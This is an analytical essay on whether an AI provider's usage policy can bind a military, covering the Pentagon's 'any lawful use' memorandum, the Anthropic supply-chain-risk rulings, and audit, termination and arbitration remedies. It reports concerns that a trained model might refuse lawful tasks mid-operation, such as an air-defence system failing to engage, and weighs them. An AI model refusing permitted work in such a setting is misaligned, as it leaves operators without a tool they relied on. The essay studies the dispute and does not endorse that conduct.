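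| Could the host recognise a violation by opening the content? | Probably, because keeping civilians' calls in bulk is itself the violation | Often, because the text shows whose conversations they are | Often not, because it depends on what the customer does with the ranking |
| What the customer loses when service ends | Any recordings it hasn't copied | Future transcripts | Future rankings |
| What the customer keeps | Copies, and whatever its staff learned from the calls | Every transcript it saved | Every ranking it saved |

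Microsoft's difficulty therefore came partly from its own choice. It had the recordings on its servers but declined to listen to them, because customers have to be able to trust a cloud company with their files. A language model provider could settle much less by reading its customers' content, so it would depend even more on outside evidence, which would have to come from someone who knew about both the attack and the software.

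A customer who uses a model also loses less in a cutoff than one who rents storage. Azure's AI reportedly helped transcribe and translate intercepted material, which the army could then compare with the output of its own targeting systems. An hour of speech contains roughly 9,000 words, or about 50 to 100 kilobytes of text. Transcripts of 200 million hours of calls would therefore need only 10 to 20 terabytes, which would fit on a few hard disks. Nobody has reported that Unit 8200 transcribed everything, but a customer who had done so could lose all the audio and still have a written record of most of what was said. A list of twelve ranked vehicles is smaller still and reaches the customer within seconds, so a provider would not have 50 days in which to withhold it.

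A language model may be harder to replace than cloud storage, however. One company's storage works much like another's, and the Israeli army could apparently move its files within weeks. A military that loses a model has to test a new one and rewrite the instructions its software sends. The Pentagon wanted to drop Anthropic but still gave itself six months to do so. The threat of withdrawal can therefore give a model provider some influence over what a customer does next, if the provider can carry it out and no rival's model is already installed on the same network.

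## "Any lawful use" terms and the Anthropic lawsuits: whether a usage policy can bind a military

Microsoft could suspend services to Israel's Ministry of Defense partly because its terms of service allowed it to. In January 2026 the Pentagon set out to remove suppliers' limits on lawful uses from its own AI contracts. Secretary Hegseth's January 9 memorandum requires an "any lawful use" term in "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The memorandum also requires the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", according to an April 8 order by the Washington appeals court, listed in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of the case.

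### What the term changes

An "any lawful use" term replaces the supplier's list of barred uses with the limits set by law. Anthropic's policy for department work forbids a drone from taking vehicle 7 from Claude's ranking and attacking it with no human decision. The term allows the same attack if the department has approved the weapon and the strike obeys the law of war. If no law covers a use, the department may do as it chooses, and its lawyers are the first to interpret the law.

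An "any lawful use" term permits every lawful use, but the model could still refuse some of them because of its training. Hegseth wanted to remove that obstacle too. In a speech at SpaceX's Texas site, reproduced in *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026), he said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Anthropic and the department exchanged draft clauses from early December to March 4, and by the end they were arguing over a few words. Hegseth's formal determination against the company is dated March 3. The next day, Emil Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close", according to the blogger thezvi, who quotes the email in *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*. On bulk collection of data, the only change Michael still required was to replace "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with".

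Those phrases could lead to different results. Suppose an office buys the location records of a million phones, and no statute mentions such purchases. The office could say it acted in accordance with the law because it broke none. Under "only as permitted under", Anthropic could ask which law permitted the purchase. A court might not read the words so strictly, but the disagreement makes more sense if both sides expected the law to have gaps.

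### The Pentagon's case

Commanders plan around the tools they expect to have. If an air-defence crew relies on software to assign interceptors and the software refuses the task, the crew loses the seconds it needed to do the job by hand. The appeals court found this worry reasonable. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage" as expected, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

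The government also argued that it can't fully check for such failures itself. Fortune (2026) reported that government lawyers called AI models "staggeringly enormous and opaque" at a hearing on July 30. If testing can't establish how a model will behave, the department has to trust the people who train it, and by February it no longer trusted Anthropic.

The case also concerns who should set limits on a war. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington, argued that these decisions belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. Voters can't remove Amodei over a war as they can a president. The institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* says that a supplier that can withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

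A single legal standard is also easier to follow. If the department used models from eight companies, each with its own usage policy, an officer would need to know which model her software was using and whether its maker allowed the task. An integrator might replace the model, and so change the rules, without telling her. Military lawyers already know the law of war and shouldn't have to learn eight usage policies as well.

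These are good reasons for the department to reject a restriction before it signs, but weaker reasons to treat the restriction as a danger. A trained refusal might make an interceptor fail to launch, but a contract clause can't, and the department could have negotiated over refusals separately. The appeal to elected government is also incomplete, because Congress is elected too. Congress hasn't decided whether a person must approve each strike, so "any lawful use" leaves that choice to the department.

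### Anthropic's case

Anthropic defended its two restrictions on different grounds. On lethal autonomous warfare, it argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough, given the consequences of a mistake. In a January 15 email, Amodei wrote that the proposals came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave" and that he wasn't second-guessing how the department runs its operations. A manufacturer does know things about its product that a buyer's tests may miss.

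Anthropic's main concern about surveillance was a gap in the law. Amodei told the department that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance of Americans that "existing law was not written to address". Separate records of a person's movements, purchases and friends may reveal little until a model combines them for millions of people. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

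Improvements in the model should end the reliability argument but probably not the surveillance argument. Anthropic blurred this difference when it told the California court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". A Pentagon official could reasonably wonder whether Anthropic would ever have lifted the reliability-based restriction, even if Claude had become more reliable.

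In response to the charge that Anthropic wanted a veto, its lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals court in May that the government could choose not to buy the model if it didn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). This is a strong answer to the charge, since a seller has little control over a buyer who can go elsewhere. It is less reassuring for a commander in the first week of a war, who can't change suppliers before the next strike.

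On February 24, Hegseth told Anthropic that he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The department's threats were hard to reconcile, because the designation would have treated Claude as too dangerous to keep even though invoking the Act would have treated it as essential to national defence.

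### What other companies accepted

According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth said at the same meeting that the department had many other suppliers who had "never raised" Anthropic's concerns and "would never hold any veto power". The government didn't dispute her account. It is good evidence of what Hegseth said, but it doesn't show what those suppliers had signed.

OpenAI has published parts of its agreement. The UnPopulist's *Trump Wants to Destroy Anthropic Because It Is Doing Congress’ Job* reports that xAI made its own deal for classified networks at almost the same time, but gives no terms. The Decoder only presumed that the other companies in the eight agreements announced in May had accepted OpenAI's terms. Hegseth's January memorandum covers every contract for AI services, so Google, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon have presumably had to accept the "any lawful use" term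 in contracts signed since then, though this is inferred from the memorandum and not confirmed from the contracts.

Even if the providers all accepted an "any lawful use" term, their positions could differ a great deal. One contract might let the provider keep its safety settings, inspect records and leave on 30 days' notice. Another might require the provider to loosen those settings on request, give up any say over operations and not suspend service during a conflict. OpenAI says it controls its safeguards and may end its agreement over a breach, which is close to the first arrangement. The leaked terms of Israel's Nimbus contract, which reportedly bar Google and Amazon from restricting the customer's use, resemble the second.

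### Two statutes and two rulings

The department designated Anthropic under two similarly worded laws, and the difference between them largely explains why Anthropic won in California and lost in Washington.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
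| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes, according to Judge Lin | No, according to the appeals court's majority |
| Result | Unlawful designation, August 27 | Lawful exclusion by 2 to 1, September 25 |

According to Lawfare, Congress passed the first law in 2011 after a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to get malware into classified Pentagon networks. Judge Lin held that the law didn't cover a company that enforced contract terms in good faith. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and the Fifth by not giving it a chance to respond beforehand. Hegseth had also barred defence contractors from all business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military, which she ruled no statute authorised.

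In Washington, Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to ETV Bharat, the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions because it was applying a different law. It saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that intentions didn't matter under this statute. In the majority's view, Anthropic had manipulated the product's design by training restrictions into Claude.

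In April, the same court had asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. The majority based its ruling on what the company could do before delivery, writing that it was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". Anthropic's power to train the next version to follow its usage policy gave the department a reason to expect refusals, even if the policy might have looked harmless on its own.

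Henderson thought "otherwise manipulate" had to mean something hostile or deceptive, like the acts listed before it. Courts often read lists this way. For example, people would not take a courtroom sign barring "knives, guns or other objects" to cover pencils. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reverses Henderson's position in its summary of the case, where it says she argued that Anthropic did fit the legal definition of a supply-chain risk.

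The courts also differed over why the department acted. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took serious action against it, and that the speech caused the action. The majority accepted the first two points and rejected the third. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the passage in which Katsas relied on the order of events. Anthropic had argued for AI limits since its founding, yet the department included it in a $200 million award in July 2025, kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026, and acted only after he rejected the contract term.

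Lin relied on the government's explanation, in which it complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also noted that the department kept seeking a contract immediately after calling the company a risk, and that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

Katsas's timeline convincingly explains why the relationship ended when it did. It is less useful for explaining why the department chose a designation when it could have just ended the contract. Amodei's refusal was also a public statement, so the dates alone can't show whether the department was reacting to the refusal or to the publicity.

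### What the rulings leave of a usage policy

Neither court ordered the military to obey a usage restriction. The cases didn't require it, because Anthropic was challenging how the government responded when the company refused to withdraw a restriction, not alleging a breach of contract. The courts also didn't declare such restrictions void, so a department that signs a contract containing one is still bound by whatever obligation the contract creates.

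Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI supplier. Katsas wrote that the First Amendment didn't require the department to continue a contract it considered a security risk. On either view, a usage policy can bind the military only while the military is willing to keep the contract.

The Washington ruling also makes it riskier for a provider to insist on its usage policy. According to National Law Review, Anthropic argued that ordinary contract termination would have been enough, but the majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude. Henderson described a contractor's choice as "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

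Suppose a provider earns $50 million a year from its own Pentagon contract and $200 million from contractors who use its model in their work for the Pentagon. If refusing a term costs only the first contract, it loses $50 million. If refusal also carries a one-in-four chance of exclusion from the contractors' Pentagon work, the expected loss doubles to $100 million. The provider's lawyers can calculate this risk even if the department never carries out the threat or mentions it.

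An exclusion can also affect work it doesn't legally cover. The one that the appeals court upheld applies only to contractors' work for the department, unlike the broader ban that Lin struck down. But National Law Review notes that a company may not know whether accounting software built on Claude counts as part of a defence contract, and some companies may drop Anthropic entirely to be safe. Steptoe found in October that the department still hadn't posted the formal order needed to apply the exclusion broadly, and that some of its instructions might exceed its authority, but contractors who want to keep the department as a customer may comply anyway.

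The majority's reading could reach far beyond AI companies. National Law Review suggests that a software firm that can cut off non-paying customers or send out updates might now count as a risk. *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*, also in National Law Review, says the law could become a tool against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what an agency wants to do. The department may never use the law that widely, but providers have to negotiate with that possibility in mind.

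Anthropic was better placed than most companies to refuse the Pentagon. The majority pointed to reports that its valuation had passed $900 billion since the exclusion. The April order cited Amodei's remark to employees that the public saw them "as the heroes" and that their app had reached second place in the App Store. A famous company with millions of other customers may even gain from refusing, but a start-up with one large defence contract couldn't count on that. A provider also has more influence when its model can do something its rivals' models can't, as the government's continued interest in Mythos suggests, though Hegseth's threat to compel supply shows that this influence has limits.

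Lyskawa (2026), in *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*, reports that contractors may become more careful about airing disputes with the department. Outsiders learned much of what they know about these restrictions because Anthropic argued in public.

Both results could still change. Anthropic's rehearing petition of October 13 argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also objects that Hegseth skipped the law's notice and response procedure, an omission the majority considered harmless because following the procedure wouldn't have changed his decision. The government answered on November 18 that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court, Foretek reported.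 In California, Lin's ruling came with a permanent injunction, and National Law Review's second analysis, written after the September decision, reported no further action there. The government normally has 60 days to appeal, so inaction in the first weeks didn't mean it had accepted the ruling.

### What enforcement would take

If a military agrees to a usage policy and then breaks it while the contract is still in force, the provider needs four things to enforce the policy: a clause that clearly covers the use, evidence that the use happened, a useful remedy and a forum that can consider classified information. The contract rights most likely to help are the right to audit the customer's records and the right to terminate.

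| Requirement | Right to audit | Right to terminate |
|---|---|---|
| Clear clause | Can expose a difference in interpretation early, but can't settle it | Leaves the provider to act on its own reading, which the customer may contest |
| Evidence of breach | Strong, if the auditor sees what happened after delivery | None, though the contract could allow termination on suspicion |
| Remedy | None by itself | Ends future service and support, but leaves past outputs and perhaps the installed model |
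| Forum | A cleared auditor could report a finding without the secret details | Needs no court at first, but the customer may sue or retaliate |

The clause is the easiest part to fix before signing. The term "lethal autonomous warfare" leaves open whether an officer who approves a target in three seconds has made a decision. A better clause would set a condition that can be checked in a log, such as that no weapon may fire at a target from the model's output until a named officer has opened the source images and approved that target. The officer could still approve carelessly, but the parties would agree on which records to check.

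An audit could then find repeated violations without examining every record. In the earlier example, 30 of the month's 1,000 identical lists went to a firing system that attacked without a human decision. An auditor who drew 50 of the 1,000 decision records at random would have about a 79 percent chance of finding at least one violation. With 100 records, the chance would be about 96 percent. If there had been only one violation all month, a sample of 100 would have just a 10 percent chance of including it. Auditing is therefore much more likely to detect a repeated practice than a single forbidden strike. It also has to cover the military's records of what followed each output, not just the model's transcripts.

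An agreed right to inspect would also make it safer to ask questions. After the Venezuela raid, the reported question to Palantir became evidence against Anthropic. The appeals court counted a disagreement over a military operation among the reasons for the department's concern. If a contract provided for quarterly reviews, a question about last month's operation would be routine.

The department has less reason to object to an audit than to a veto, because auditors review records after a strike and can't stop it. An audit right is even compatible with an "any lawful use" term. But the auditor would then check only whether the military had obeyed the law, and the department would probably say that its own inspectors and lawyers already do that.

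Remedies are a harder problem because federal courts that hear contract claims against the government usually award money and don't order an agency to change its conduct. If a drone attacked vehicle 7 without approval, Anthropic would struggle to calculate its own loss in dollars, since the people harmed would be in or near the vehicle. The parties could agree on a sum in advance, but a payment of a few million dollars might do little to deter the Pentagon.

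The chain of contracts is another obstacle. The department's platform partners accepted Anthropic's policy for the Claude models already in service, so Anthropic would ordinarily have to bring its claim against a partner. The partner might answer that it had broken no promise itself, and it would be reluctant to blame its largest customer. A direct contract with the department, like OpenAI's, avoids this problem.

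Termination is the quickest remedy because the provider can act without going to court. But if the government runs its own copy of the model, the contract would also need to require deletion, and the provider would need an audit to confirm it. The threat of termination is most useful before the provider carries it out. After the Washington ruling, a provider must also consider that the department may respond with an exclusion.

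If the two sides went to court, secrecy could prevent a decision. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court left the parties where they had stood when they sued, because resolving a central issue would have risked exposing state secrets. A court could likewise decline to decide a provider's claim that the military had misused its model in a classified strike.

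One provision of the supply-chain laws also bars federal courts from reviewing actions taken "under such authority" if the government limits disclosure of a determination. Lawfare argued before the rulings that Anthropic had several ways around that provision, and both courts heard the company's challenges. But those cases concerned a public dispute over contract terms, and neither court had to determine what Claude had done in a particular attack.

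The parties could avoid some of this by naming an arbitrator with the necessary clearances, who would read the logs and tell the provider only whether a breach had occurred. The provider could then terminate without learning the target, the place or the weapon. The department would have to agree in advance, but since January 9 its policy has been to refuse the kind of restriction the arbitrator would enforce.
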